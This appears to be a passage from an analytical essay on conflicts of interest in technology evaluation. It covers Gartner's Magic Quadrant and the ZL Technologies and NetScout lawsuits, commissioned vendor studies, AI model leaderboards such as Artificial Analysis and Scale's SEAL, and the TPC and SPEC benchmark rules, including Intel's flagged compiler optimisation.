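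Once the chart is out, vendors can advertise with it, but Gartner's reprint rules generally require them to buy a licence first. They must show the whole chart unaltered, may not quote the passages about themselves, and must add a notice that Gartner's publications are opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact". Gartner's usage policy gives the example of a public relations chief who licenses a Magic Quadrant that puts her company among the Leaders, then emails it to possible customers. Gartner advertises reprints to vendors as a way to "generate high-quality leads".

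These copies can reach more people than the original. About 40,000 subscribers had access to the 2014 report on NetScout's market, and just over 4,000 of them opened it. Vendors bought 2,000 paper copies, as well as online reprints that readers viewed about 18,700 times.

Gartner can sell reprints to whichever vendors do well, so it doesn't need any particular vendor to win. But a vendor has little reason to license a chart in which it did badly, so Gartner gains from having several satisfied Leaders in each market. Readers of a reprint can at least see where the vendor's rivals stand, but they probably won't receive a report by another analyst firm that rated the vendor poorly.

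### Reports that vendors order

Analyst firms also write reports to order, often under the same brand as their independent research. Forrester, one of Gartner's main rivals, rates vendors in its Forrester Wave series and separately sells Total Economic Impact studies. A vendor commissions a study and introduces Forrester's consultants to some of its customers. The consultants interview these customers, combine their answers into an imaginary typical customer and estimate the product's costs and benefits, usually over three years. The headline figure is often a return on investment.

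In its standard disclosures, Forrester names the vendor that commissioned the study and says that the vendor supplied the customers' names and reviewed the draft, but that Forrester kept editorial control. It also warns readers not to treat the study as a comparison with competitors. IDC, another large analyst firm, similarly separates its own vendor assessments, called MarketScapes, from the white papers that vendors sponsor.

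The choice of which customers to interview can affect the result more than anything the consultants do. Suppose a product has 20 customers whose returns average 50%, with a standard deviation of 60 percentage points. If the vendor introduces only the five with the highest returns, their average will typically be about 123%, even if every interview and calculation is accurate. Concern for Forrester's reputation might stop a consultant from inventing savings, but the result would still leave out the other 15 customers.

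A commissioned study should therefore carry much less weight than a Magic Quadrant or a Forrester Wave, which vendors do not commission. Buyers may not notice the difference when both are downloads from the vendor's website with a well-known analyst firm's name on the cover.

### Gartner's safeguards

Gartner answers the charge that vendors can buy a rating with rules about what vendors can and can't get for their money. In *What does it cost to be included in Gartner research*, DiPerna (2019) answers "nothing". DiPerna worked for Gartner's ombudsman, an internal office that handles complaints about its research. Any vendor can ask to brief an analyst about its products for free, and Gartner held more than 12,000 such briefings in 2018. According to DiPerna, vendors subscribe because analysts talk to thousands of technology buyers and can pass on, in general terms, what those buyers want.

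Vendors can also buy advisory sessions with analysts. Gartner (2025) says analysts may not use these sessions to discuss forthcoming research or advise a vendor on improving its position. In another post, Gartner (2025) says several analysts must agree on each Magic Quadrant, colleagues review it, and every vendor can check the facts before publication.

According to the same post, a vendor cannot withdraw. This is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it stops a sponsor from suppressing a bad result. Microsoft could hold back Mindcraft's second test of Linux, at least by Weiner's first account, but NetScout could not keep itself out of Gartner's report. In January 2014 NetScout's chief executive demanded that Gartner either rate the company as the leading vendor or remove it from the report, and threatened legal action. Gartner published the report with NetScout among the Challengers.

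People who have worked with the system mostly agree that vendors cannot buy better ratings. Rich, a Gartner analyst for seven years, reports in *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants* (2013) never seeing a manager ask for a better rating because a client had spent more. Analysts' pay did not depend on vendors' spending, and many analysts disliked vendors so much that an attempt to buy influence was more likely to backfire than to work. *Do you need to pay Gartner to be in the Magic Quadrant* (2016), by a specialist who had spent 15 years managing vendors' relations with analysts, describes big spenders that Gartner left out and non-clients that it placed well.

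Gartner analysts' pay has not always been so separate from sales. Rich recalls that until about 2001, analysts earned extra for "strategy days" with vendors. Some nearly doubled their salaries, and a few effectively blackmailed vendors into buying more days. Gartner then stopped the extra pay.

The NetScout case casts some doubt on how complete that reform was. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court's summary of the evidence, the analysts who marketed and provided consulting to vendors also helped decide where vendors went on the chart, and Gartner judged these analysts partly on the revenue they brought in. At that stage, the court had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to NetScout, which was resisting dismissal, and no trial ever tested this account. But the account concerns 2013, more than six years after Rich had left. Gartner's June 2025 statement about dealings with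 vendors covers what analysts may discuss, but not how Gartner pays them.

### What a paying vendor gets

A vendor can gain from spending money with Gartner even if nobody sells it a rating. Rich estimated that any vendor could brief an analyst about once a quarter, whereas clients had longer and more frequent calls. A strategy day also gave a vendor time with the analyst in person. Rich thought this contact could influence an analyst a little over the years, though a clever vendor could achieve much the same without paying.

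Amrit Williams, another former Gartner analyst, rejected the charge of pay for play. But he also said, as quoted in Seebacher's *How Vendors Learn to Play the Gartner Game*, that paying an analyst firm gives a vendor access to analysts' opinions about the market, and that "aligning with their thinking provides better positioning".

Suppose two vendors have equally good products, and only one is a Gartner client. In the spring, an analyst tells the client that buyers will soon want everything delivered over the internet. The client rewrites its product plans and describes them in Gartner's survey that autumn. It may now score higher for completeness of vision, although its product is no better. The analyst never mentioned a forthcoming report and so broke no rule. The advice may even have been good for the vendor's customers, which makes the advantage hard to object to or remove.

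Simply comparing clients with non-clients could not measure this effect. Large vendors tend to have bigger sales and support teams, which raise their scores for ability to execute, and they can afford to spend more with Gartner. A good rating can also lead to spending, because Leaders buy reprints. Gartner has the records for a convincing study, which would follow vendors before and after they became clients and compare them with similar vendors that never did.

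Public evidence of that kind is very thin. What numbers there are come from NetScout's lawsuit, and they cover one chart.

### ZL Technologies and NetScout

ZL Technologies sells software for storing and searching company email. Gartner had called ZL a Niche Player since 2005, while rating its much larger competitor Symantec a Leader. ZL sued Gartner in 2009 for defamation and false advertising, among other claims, and sought $132 million, according to Daily Research News Online's *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009).

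ZL alleged that its product searched email more than a thousand times as fast as Symantec's and that Gartner had tested neither. It also argued that Gartner gave too much weight to sales and marketing. ZL said the US Department of Veterans Affairs had relied entirely on the Magic Quadrant when it chose another product. Gartner did not dispute that ZL's software worked well, and had praised its performance, prices and support in the same research.

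Federal judge Jeremy Fogel dismissed the claims in November 2009 but let ZL file a new complaint. That complaint alleged an "inherent conflict of interest", as Research Live's *ZL files fresh libel complaint against Gartner* reported. Fogel dismissed it too, according to Research Live (2010), and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 2011.

The appeals judges asked whether a reasonable reader would take "Niche Player" as a statement of objective fact. They considered the general tone of the report, whether its language was figurative or exaggerated, and whether anyone could prove the rating true or false. Gartner had presented the ratings as its own view and based them on abstract qualities, so the judges treated the ratings as opinions, which the US Constitution protects.

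Under this reasoning, payments from vendors made no difference. ZL wanted to add allegations that Gartner shared directors and shareholders with Symantec and that some of the vendors it rated paid it hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Fogel thought such facts might be evidence of bias but could not turn an opinion into a factual claim, "even if Gartner is really a gun for hire", as Tushnet put it. The courts therefore never had to decide whether ZL had the better product or whether Symantec had benefited from paying Gartner.

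ZL moved up to the Visionaries in December 2011 and to the Leaders in late 2013. Seebacher did not know how much ZL was spending with Gartner by then, so its rise could reflect a better company, better relations with analysts or both.

NetScout's case was more directly about money. The company had turned down Gartner's consulting services, and in its 2014 complaint it called pay to play "the worst kept secret in the IT industry" (quoted in Nicastro, *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant 'Pay to Play' Model*). A Connecticut judge refused to dismiss the case at an early stage, according to APMdigest's *Connecticut Court Issues Decision in Favor of NetScout* (2015), so this time the courts did look at evidence.

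Some of Gartner's internal emails looked bad, though not as bad as the sequence of events in December 2013. In January of that year, Jonah Kowall, a research vice president, complained to a sales colleague that NetScout did not attend Gartner's shows or buy its advisory services.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2 | Kowall sends colleagues a draft chart with NetScout among the Leaders |
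| December 3 | NetScout tells Gartner it won't take part in a proposed strategy day |
| December 4 | A new draft puts NetScout on the line between Leaders and Challengers |
| December 5 | Kowall changes some weights "to give us better control", and NetScout moves further into the Challengers |

The Connecticut Supreme Court interpreted these events as innocent. The analysts were openly debating where to put many vendors. The changes moved almost all of them to worse positions, and NetScout's position relative to the others stayed about the same. None of the messages linked a change to a vendor's spending. Kowall had even written on December 4 that NetScout should "technically" be a Leader, or at least on the line.

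NetScout also hired an expert, who found a correlation between vendors' spending on consulting and their positions on the chart. But the expert got that result by leaving out the two vendors that spent the most, both of which Gartner had placed no higher than NetScout. The trial judge called the omission "manipulation of evidence", and the Supreme Court agreed. The expert pointed out that the two vendors had done better in Magic Quadrants for other markets, but this did not persuade the judges.

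The judges had good reason to reject that analysis, but one chart could not have settled the question. On a chart with 15 vendors, the correlation between spending and position has to be about 0.5 before a standard statistical test can distinguish it from chance. A smaller effect, such as a slight advantage for clients near the border of the Leaders quadrant, would almost certainly go unnoticed. Researchers would need to combine many charts to find it.

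In January 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's 2017 decision for Gartner. It found too little evidence of pay to play to put before a jury. It also treated everything Gartner had written about NetScout as opinion, including the statement that Challengers were "struggling to deal with new technical demands", which the trial judge had thought might be factual. The court compared Gartner's claims of objectivity to puffery, the vague boasts in advertisements that reasonable buyers don't rely on.

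The ruling counts in Gartner's favour, but it was narrower than Gartner (2020) suggests in saying that the case "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research". A determined opponent with access to internal emails and to the totals that other vendors had paid could not show that money had changed a rating. But the law protects an honest opinion even when it is mistaken, and neither lawsuit led anyone to compare the ratings with how the products performed or how their buyers fared.

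Gartner's success in court also weakens its argument about reputation, because readers can seldom detect bias in a rating that nobody can prove false. A client who buys from a Leader and is satisfied will not find out whether a Niche Player would have served it better. Concern for reputation probably does keep firms from selling ratings outright, since an angry vendor or former employee could expose them and the loss would be enormous. It protects much less against a small bias toward familiar companies, which the analysts themselves may not notice.

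### Companies that rank AI models

Some companies that rank AI models make money much as Gartner does. Artificial Analysis runs benchmarks on models from the leading developers, combines the scores into an "Intelligence Index" and publishes the ranking for free. It sells subscriptions and private benchmarking, and its customers include AI companies. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, told the podcast *Latent Space* in early 2026 that nobody can pay for a place in the public rankings. They also described a "mystery shopper" policy of testing models through accounts that developers cannot recognise. A developer that gave known evaluators a faster or better version of its model would risk being caught.

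Outsiders can check this kind of ranking more easily than a Magic Quadrant, because many of the benchmarks are public. But choosing and weighting the benchmarks still takes judgment. Suppose model A scores 80 in programming and 60 in science, while model B scores 66 and 76. If programming counts for 60% of the index and science for 40%, A wins by 72 to 70. If the weights are reversed, B wins by 72 to 68. Both rankings would be accurate, and a firm that sells services to both developers would have to choose between them. Publishing the weights before testing the models would make it harder for the firm to choose weights to favor a particular model.

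Scale AI has a more direct conflict of interest. Its main business has been supplying AI developers with training data that people have written or labelled. In 2024 it also began to rank those developers' models on its SEAL leaderboards, using private questions. Scale said at the launch that it would list a model only if its developer was encountering the questions for the first time, to stop developers from training on them. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to cheat, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Scale's results.

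In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Gartner can do without any one vendor, but Scale cannot easily break with a company that owns almost half of it. Scale's rankings may still be fair, and a suspiciously high score for a Meta model would attract attention. But readers have more reason to check a ranking against other sources when it compares Meta's models with those of its competitors.

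The deal also affected the customers whose business might have kept Scale honest. Press reports at the time said Google and OpenAI were cutting back their work with Scale, largely because they worried that Meta might learn about their research. They had no particular complaint about the leaderboards, but each rival developer that leaves reduces the income Scale would lose by favouring Meta. It would be useful to know what share of its revenue any company that ranks AI models gets from the developers it ranks. Gartner gives its shareholders roughly this figure for technology vendors.

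## The case for paid auditors under common rules: the TPC

A company that publishes a result with the TPC, the database benchmark consortium, normally runs the test itself and chooses and pays the auditor. That gives the sponsor most of the advantages Microsoft had in the Mindcraft test. Vendors and buyers still relied on TPC results for years because rivals can check them, which nobody can do with a Magic Quadrant. The sponsor has to publish enough detail for a competitor to try to show that the score is wrong.

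The TPC didn't start out with all of its rules. Its members added several of them after a specific abuse or dispute.

### From TP1 to the fair use policy

In the early 1980s, banks and shops began to connect cash machines and tills directly to their databases, and computer makers competed to handle the most transactions. Many quoted scores on TP1, a test that began at IBM. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) describes two major flaws in TP1. It fed transactions to the computer in batches, leaving out the network and the pauses of real users, which inflated the scores. It was also loosely defined, and nobody supervised its use.

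In April 1985, the database researcher Jim Gray and 24 colleagues anonymously proposed a better test, DebitCredit, in the trade magazine *Datamation*. It included the network and the users, and 95% of transactions had to finish in less than a second. A faster system had to serve more users and hold a bigger database, so the test would not become too easy as computers improved. Vendors also had to state the cost of the whole system, including five years of maintenance. Until then, they had often given the price of only part of the system they tested.

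People in the industry praised DebitCredit, but vendors often dropped its key requirements to improve their scores. Two DebitCredit results could therefore come from quite different tests. Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, campaigned for an organisation that would supervise testing, and on August 10, 1988 he persuaded eight companies to form the TPC.

The TPC published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. It was based on DebitCredit but had stricter checks that the system processed and stored data reliably, so that vendors could not report a peak speed they were unable to sustain. Sponsors also had to publish all their test data in a full disclosure report.

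The first results appeared in July 1990, and rival vendors soon complained about them. Vendors could now read how a competitor had obtained its score, but the TPC had no procedure for handling objections. During 1990 and 1991 it gave that job to its Technical Advisory Board, which investigates each challenge and makes a recommendation to the full membership for a vote.

By the spring of 1991, companies were running large advertising campaigns based on their TPC results, and the advertisements often claimed far more than the results supported. The TPC could remove a bad result but had no control over how a vendor used a good one. In June 1991, the TPC adopted a fair use policy, which requires publicity to be accurate and reasonably complete.

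### Oracle's discrete transactions

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database software purely to raise its TPC-A scores. The feature, called discrete transactions, let the database process short, simple transactions with less bookkeeping. Standish said it was a benchmark special because typical customers wouldn't use it. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification and that no TPC rule mentioned benchmark specials.

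Shanley, writing for the TPC, conceded that Oracle had a point. The rules required sponsors to use commercially available software, but a vendor could comply by hiding a special feature in a product it sold.

In September 1993 the TPC passed Clause 0.2, which bans "benchmark specials", meaning any technology or pricing whose main purpose is to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". SPEC has a similar rule. The TPC's clause took effect for TPC-A in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn its results rather than test its discrete transactions feature against the clause. The TPC therefore never decided whether the feature was a benchmark special.

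The dispute also showed that challenges came too late, because by the time the TPC removed a result, the sponsor had already advertised it and competitors might have lost sales. Later in 1993 the TPC created a group of certified auditors who had to approve every result before publication. Shanley judged that the auditors stopped most bad results, but did not say how many they rejected.

### How a result gets published today

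Under the current version of its policies, 6.20, the TPC certifies individual auditors rather than firms (TPC, 2024). Candidates normally take a written exam with a pass mark of 85%, serve an apprenticeship with an existing auditor and have an interview before the members vote on them. The TPC can waive the exam, apprenticeship and interview for people who have audited its benchmarks before.

The sponsor, which need not be a TPC member, picks an auditor from the certified list, negotiates a rate and pays the auditor directly. Other fields have tried having someone else choose the auditor. The TPC's payment rules set no fee scale and don't explicitly ban fees that depend on the outcome, although auditors must pledge to work independently.

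The auditor decides how thorough the audit should be and whether to visit the test site. A new set-up calls for a full audit, with direct access to the sponsor's staff and machines. If the auditor has seen a similar, highly automated set-up before, checking what has changed may be enough. A score far above earlier ones calls for closer checks. The auditor mainly checks the method, while the sponsor vouches for the accuracy of the information it supplies. Where a rule is ambiguous, the auditor should choose the more conservative reading. A sponsor that disagrees can appeal to the Technical Advisory Board and then to the members.

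A satisfied auditor signs a letter of attestation, which goes into the full disclosure report with the source code, configuration files and any price quotes from other suppliers. The sponsor must file the report on the day it announces the result. Another member should be able to recreate the result from this material, and competitors may copy the tuning methods in it for their own TPC tests.

The rules are stricter when a sponsor tests another vendor's product without permission. The result stays private for 60 days, and members can challenge it by arguing that the sponsor did not make a good-faith effort to get the best performance from the product. Mindcraft's first test of Linux would have been hard to defend against such a challenge.

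### Challenges and the 2% threshold

For other results, a 60-day review begins when the result appears on the TPC's website. Any member can object that the result breaks a particular clause of the benchmark. The sponsor has seven days to reply, and if the reply doesn't settle the matter, the Technical Advisory Board hears both sides. Withdrawing the result doesn't end the review. If the product isn't on sale yet, members have until 60 days after it becomes available to check whatever they could not examine at first.

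The board then considers the combined effect of all the violations. If they change the performance or price-performance figure by more than 2%, the board recommends that members find the result non-compliant. For example, a forbidden setting that added 1.5% to a sponsor's score would usually count as an insignificant deviation. If a second forbidden setting added another 1%, the total would be about 2.5%, and the board would recommend a finding of non-compliance.

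Some violations make a result non-compliant however small their effect on the score. They include using a benchmark special, failing the audit requirements and running a database that does not work correctly. The threshold also does not apply to a sponsor that has already broken the same clause twice in two years.

| Members' decision | What happens to the result |
|---|---|
| No violation | The TPC gives it "accepted" status |
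| Insignificant deviation | It stays on the list, but within 30 days the sponsor must explain the violation, estimate its effect and correct what it can without a new test |
| Non-compliant | The TPC withdraws it and shows it as withdrawn for 120 days, and the sponsor must stop using it in marketing |

The members may not meet for some time, so the board can set an earlier deadline for a correction. If the sponsor misses it, the board recommends treating the delay as a major breach of policy. The board and the TPC's Steering Committee can also agree to withdraw a result immediately.

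Once the TPC has accepted a result, members can raise new technical objections only in cases of fraud or serious violations, though they can still object that the price is wrong or that the product is not available. The TPC says it limits technical objections because results soon lose their commercial importance and it has few resources for reviewing old ones. A result with a subtle technical error that nobody notices during the review can therefore stay on the list.

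### Fines for misleading publicity

The fair use rules cover advertisements, press releases and even remarks at press conferences. A claim must be true, include a date, and link to the official result. A knowledgeable non-expert must be able to verify it from public information. The rules forbid estimates, even cautious ones. In one example from TPC's policies, a company advertises an estimated 40,000 transactions a minute and later achieves 41,000. The company has still broken the rules, though less seriously than if it had achieved only 35,000.

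Members decide whether a violation is insignificant, minor or major. For a major violation, they can fine the company $500 to $2,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 if it has committed another major fair use violation in the past four years. They can also demand a correction, issue a press release or start expulsion proceedings, which require the votes of two-thirds of the members. The TPC asks non-members to follow the same rules but, apart from its rights to its name and trademarks, has less power over them.

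The best-known case again involved Oracle. In August 2009 it advertised in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than an IBM system with a published result on TPC-C, the replacement for TPC-A, which simulates the processing of customer orders. Oracle promised the figures for October 14 but had no official result when the advertisement appeared. The TPC reprimanded and fined Oracle and told it to stop running the advertisement (TPC, 2009). It found that nobody could check the claim, not that Oracle's system was slower than IBM's.

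The fine was $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). It was less than the $15,000 each member paid in annual dues, and CIO Australia's *Oracle fined by TPC over benchmarking claims* called it trivial for a company of Oracle's size. It was probably also a small fraction of the cost of the advertisements. Microsoft had to pay the previous fine, $5,000 in 2005, for unsupported claims about its SQL Server database, according to Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009).

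Bad publicity was probably a more serious penalty than a fine. But TPC spokesman Michael Majdalany told eWeek that the organisation had fined Oracle and other companies before without ever publicising a violation. Buyers therefore had no way of knowing which vendors had broken the rules.

The case also shows how much the TPC depends on competitors to report misleading claims. IBM, whose system Oracle claimed to beat, filed the complaint. A company is almost certain to notice when a rival names it in a national newspaper, but an exaggeration that doesn't hurt any particular member is less likely to lead to a complaint.

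### Members who judge their own cases

Under the heading "Non-recusal", the TPC's policies allow members of the Technical Advisory Board and the Steering Committee to vote on matters that involve their own employers.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because no company can have more than one of the advisory board's seven seats. When all seven members attend, a motion needs four votes, and the sponsor's representative has only one. But the board can meet with only four members, and a motion then needs three votes, so a sponsor with one ally could block it. Any TPC member can still propose that the next general meeting find the result non-compliant, and the sponsor has one vote among many at that meeting.

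Competitors also have seats, and they would gain if a strong result were removed. With enough interested parties on both sides, the vote may be reasonably fair. The greater danger is probably that vendors will go easy on each other, since those that expect to submit aggressive results have a reason not to set a strict precedent. The TPC publishes too little about its deliberations for outsiders to tell whether this happens.

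The TPC is stricter about its pre-publication boards, which are panels of at least three experts that can approve results on some of its simpler benchmarks in place of an auditor. A sponsor may not sit on the board that reviews its own result.

Auditors depend on the companies they audit. Sponsors pay them, and member companies vote on whether to certify them or revoke their certification. Removal requires a simple majority of members, so an auditor who offended one sponsor would be fairly safe, but one who took a strict view of a practice that most vendors shared would be in a weaker position.

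### Failed audits stay private

Everything a sponsor tells an auditor is confidential until the sponsor releases it. Once the sponsor files a full disclosure report, the auditor can discuss what is in the report and how they verified the result. If the sponsor gives up on the test, it doesn't have to release anything. The TPC "strongly encourages" sponsors to let auditors discuss compliance problems whether or not a result is published, but each sponsor decides. AI evaluators often work under similar restrictions.

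The secrecy makes it impossible to measure how well the audits work. If auditors rejected a tenth of results, that would be good evidence of strictness, but outsiders can't calculate the rejection rate. Withdrawn results also disappear from the TPC's public list after 120 days, and only members can consult the full record.

Confidentiality could also help a sponsor find a more lenient auditor. Auditors are supposed to tell each other regularly about their decisions, which would make this harder, but they may need the sponsor's agreement to share confidential details.

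A sponsor can also run the test as often as it likes and submit only its best result. This matters less for a TPC benchmark than for tests of an AI model or a drug, because everyone understands that the score is the best a vendor could achieve after careful tuning, and competitors can do the same. But a buyer can learn little from it about how the system will perform with ordinary settings and staff.

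### Gaming within the rules

Vendors still found ways to improve their results after the ban on benchmark specials. *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon* (Prickett Morgan, 2004) reports that some of the worst gaming on TPC-C involved prices rather than speed. In the early years, sponsors had to include the cost of the terminals that real users would need, and vendors soon created special, surprisingly cheap terminals. Later they claimed "large systems" discounts of up to 40% or 50%, which ordinary customers could seldom get.

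Suppose a system has a list price of $1 million and handles 100,000 transactions per minute. Its price-performance figure is $10 per transaction per minute, and a 50% discount cuts that to $5 without any change to the product. Clause 0.2 had banned artificial pricing since 1993, but in 2004 the TPC was still working on rules to make vendors show the discount on each component and use the price for a single purchase.

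Gaming did more damage to TPC-D, a benchmark for the complicated questions that managers ask of large databases. Such questions are supposed to be unpredictable, but the benchmark used a fixed set. Some vendors had their systems do part of the work in advance, which made the answers come back faster. Members could not agree on whether to allow this, so the TPC split the benchmark into TPC-H, which prohibited it, and TPC-R, which allowed it but which vendors largely ignored.

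Stricter auditors could not have solved either problem. Auditors check results against the benchmark's rules, and changing those rules takes a vote open to all members, including any who benefit from a loophole.

### One auditor and few results

TPC's *Who We Are* lists a single certified auditor, Doug Johnson of the consulting firm InfoSizing. An older TPC list, also undated, had four auditors at two firms. Sponsors have the right to choose their auditor, but with only one listed, they now have very little choice.

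With only one auditor, a sponsor can't shop for a lenient one, and the auditor doesn't have to worry about losing work to a competitor. In Lizzeri's model, a monopoly certifier may reveal very little, but a TPC auditor doesn't decide what the public sees, because the sponsor has to publish the full disclosure report. But the system depends on one person's availability and judgment, and there is no second certified auditor to compare decisions with. Because InfoSizing also sells advice on designing and managing benchmarks, the TPC's requirement that auditors avoid conflicts of interest is especially important.

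The number of new results each year has fallen even more sharply. By January 1998, a little over five years after the first TPC-C result, the benchmark had 143 official results, or about 27 a year. The ten most recent results that TPC listed in August 2025 went back to November 2020, which is about two a year. Eight of the ten came from TTA, a South Korean standards and testing organisation, and the other two from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. None came from IBM, Oracle or Microsoft, which once competed on this benchmark.

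Other TPC benchmarks are somewhat more active. Alibaba Cloud and Dell submitted TPC-H results in June 2026. TPCx-AI, a machine-learning benchmark launched in 2022, had 17 audited results by 2023, according to the TPC's newsletters.

Cost is one possible reason for the decline. In the 1990s, companies were already spending hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, on TPC tests. TPC-C requires a bigger database for a higher score, so by 2004 a powerful server needed tens of terabytes of disk storage, and the disks typically made up about half the system's cost. Tencent's 2023 result used 1,650 machines. TPCx-AI is cheaper to set up because the TPC supplies the software, which may help explain why it attracted more results. But high costs did not deter vendors in the 1990s, when TPC-C was most popular and gaming was also common.

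A change in the market fits the timing better. Several vendors that used to compete have merged, as when Oracle bought Sun and IBM bought the database company Netezza. Many customers now rent databases over the internet and can try one for a few dollars, so they have less need for an expensive official result. Szárnyas, a board member of a similar benchmark organisation for graph databases, writes in *Database benchmarks* that the field has moved toward simpler leaderboards, which skip the audit and let vendors test new versions quickly. No survey of vendors shows how much each reason mattered.

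Vendors still use the TPC's tests. In 2026 Snowflake, which sells an online database, ran the TPC-H queries itself and published what others would need to repeat the test. In *TPC-H for less than a cent*, ClickHouse used the same queries to compare its online database with those of four competitors, including Snowflake. ClickHouse's database was competitive on speed and came first on performance for the money. The company published its scripts and results.

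Publishing the scripts partly replaces an audit, because a doubtful reader can rent the same databases and rerun the queries. It does less to ensure that a vendor has tuned its competitors' products as well as its own, and unequal tuning was the main problem with Mindcraft's test. The TPC's 60-day rule for tests of other vendors' products covers only official results.

Where official results continue, there may be too few competitors to check them. In September 2026 the highest active TPC-C result on TPC's list was Alibaba's, from January 2025, at about 2.06 billion transactions a minute, and the second highest was TTA's, at 279,185. A vendor 1% behind Alibaba would have had good reason to spend weeks studying the full disclosure report for mistakes. But Alibaba's result was more than 7,000 times TTA's, so no mistake that a challenger could plausibly find would change the ranking.

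## The case for review by competitors: SPEC and MLPerf

At SPEC and MLCommons, a sponsor's competitors review its results before publication and do most of the checking that the TPC leaves to an auditor. A competitor's engineers know how to tune the same kind of machine, their employer may lose sales if an inflated score stands, and the sponsor doesn't pay them. But they can only check what the sponsor discloses. In 2024 SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 results for servers with Intel processors, all of which its reviewers had accepted.

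### How SPEC checks a result

SPEC began in 1988, the same year as the TPC, and like the TPC it had help from the trade press. According to SPEC (2024), *Electronic Engineering Times* prompted and sponsored its creation, and Hewlett-Packard, Sun, Apollo and MIPS did the development work together. SPEC now has more than 120 members, including vendors, universities and government agencies.

Its SPEC CPU benchmark measures how fast a computer does heavy calculation. SPEC (2026) released the current version in May 2026, with 52 tests based on real programs, such as a chess engine and a Python interpreter. The tester supplies the computer and a compiler, which translates the source code SPEC provides into instructions for the processor. A better compiler can make the same program run much faster, so a vendor can raise its score without changing the processor.

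For each test, SPEC's tools divide the time a reference machine took by the time the tested machine took. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which for ten tests is the tenth root of their product. Doubling the machine's speed on one of the ten therefore raises the overall score by about 7%.

Vendors can report two kinds of score. For a base score, the tester must compile all the programs in a suite with the same optimisations, as a customer with little time for tuning might. For a peak score, the tester can choose different settings for each program. A sponsor that publishes a peak score on SPEC's website must publish the base score too, so readers can see how much the extra tuning improved the score.

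The tester must also run each test more than once. With three runs, SPEC's tools use the median time, and with two they use the slower one. If run times vary by about 1%, using the slower of two runs lengthens the reported time by roughly half a percent on average, whereas using the fastest of three would shorten it by about 0.8%. These rules remove the benefit of a lucky run within one session, but a tester can still repeat the whole session and submit the best one.

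SPEC requires sponsors to disclose enough for others to reproduce a public result. The disclosure names the test sponsor and the organisation that ran the test, and includes the configuration file and an explanation of every tuning option. All the components must be on general sale within three months. Reproducing a result takes fairly little effort by the standards of the TPC. A complete run of a suite took between five and ten hours on one server from 2019, according to SPEC's overview of the benchmark.

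Anyone with a licence can submit a result. A licence for the 2026 version costs new customers $3,000 but is free for accredited academic institutions. Members pay nothing to publish, while others pay $500 per result, according to SPEC's *Submitting OSG Benchmark Results*.

Review usually takes two weeks. The chair of the relevant committee assigns each result to at least one primary reviewer, who should not work for a company whose technology affected the score. For a Dell server with an Intel processor, that would rule out employees of Dell and Intel. Other committee members can examine the result and ask questions. If they can't settle a problem, the committee votes on whether the result complies with the rules. A sponsor that loses can appeal to a steering committee and then to SPEC's board, or withdraw the result.

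SPEC CPU has no independent auditor, and a stated assumption of its rules is that the tester is honest. SPEC states in a disclaimer that submitters are responsible for published results and that it does not warrant the accuracy of the data.

Vendors can publish a SPEC CPU score in a press release without submitting it for review, but any SPEC member can then demand the raw result file. The vendor must hand it over within ten working days, and it immediately becomes public. In SPEC's own example, a company advertises a score of 1,000, and the file shows that it used 50 chips. A rival can then point out that its own machine scored 999 with 25 chips.

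SPEC also lets companies publish estimated performance scores, which the TPC forbids, as long as the word "estimated" or "est." appears next to each number. SPEC argues that chips take years to design and that companies need a way to compare planned products.

### Intel's compiler

SPEC's rules have long required optimisations to be useful beyond the benchmark. Under the rules for the previous version, SPEC CPU 2017, a sponsor that published a result was claiming that its methods would speed up a larger class of programs than SPEC's own tests. SPEC (2020) admitted that it was sometimes hard to tell a legitimate optimisation from one that helped only the benchmark.

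In early 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had crossed that line on a test called xalancbmk, which converts documents in XML, a format for structured data, into other formats such as web pages. The test was one of ten in each of the two integer suites, which measure work other than heavy decimal arithmetic. According to the note that SPEC added to the affected results, the compiler changed the program in a way that relied on "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" and had "narrow applicability". SPEC did not describe the change in the note.

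Reports describe the size of the gain differently. In *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), ServeTheHome expected a fairly small effect on overall scores because only one test was involved. In its follow-up, *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, it reported an overall gain in single digits. Fudzilla (2024) cited an estimate by the technology site Phoronix of 9% for the suite that measures speed on one task at a time and about 4% for the suite that runs many copies at once.

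These figures are consistent, because the two suites measure different things and each overall score is the geometric mean of ten tests. A 9% gain overall means that xalancbmk alone ran 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, times as fast, and a 4% gain means that it ran about 1.5 times as fast.

ServeTheHome found signs of this in the published results. It compared an HPE server using the affected compiler with a Dell server that had newer, slightly faster Intel processors and a newer compiler without the optimisation. The Dell server was faster in nine of the ten tests but clearly slower in the tenth, xalancbmk, although the two generations of processor had almost the same design. The servers differed in other ways too, so the comparison is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

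For example, a server from the Chinese company Nettrix with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8480+ processors had a base score of 14.4 in the single-task suite. If the compiler contributed the full 9%, the score would otherwise have been about 13.2. By comparison, SPEC requires a new result when a product turns out to be more than 1.75% slower than the pre-production version a sponsor tested.

SPEC published the Nettrix result on January 10, 2023 and produced the version with the warning on January 29, 2024, so the score had stood for just over a year. A result from a test in March 2023 carries the same warning (SPEC, 2023). Nettrix used a version of the compiler that Intel built in March 2022, so some results could have stood for nearly two years.

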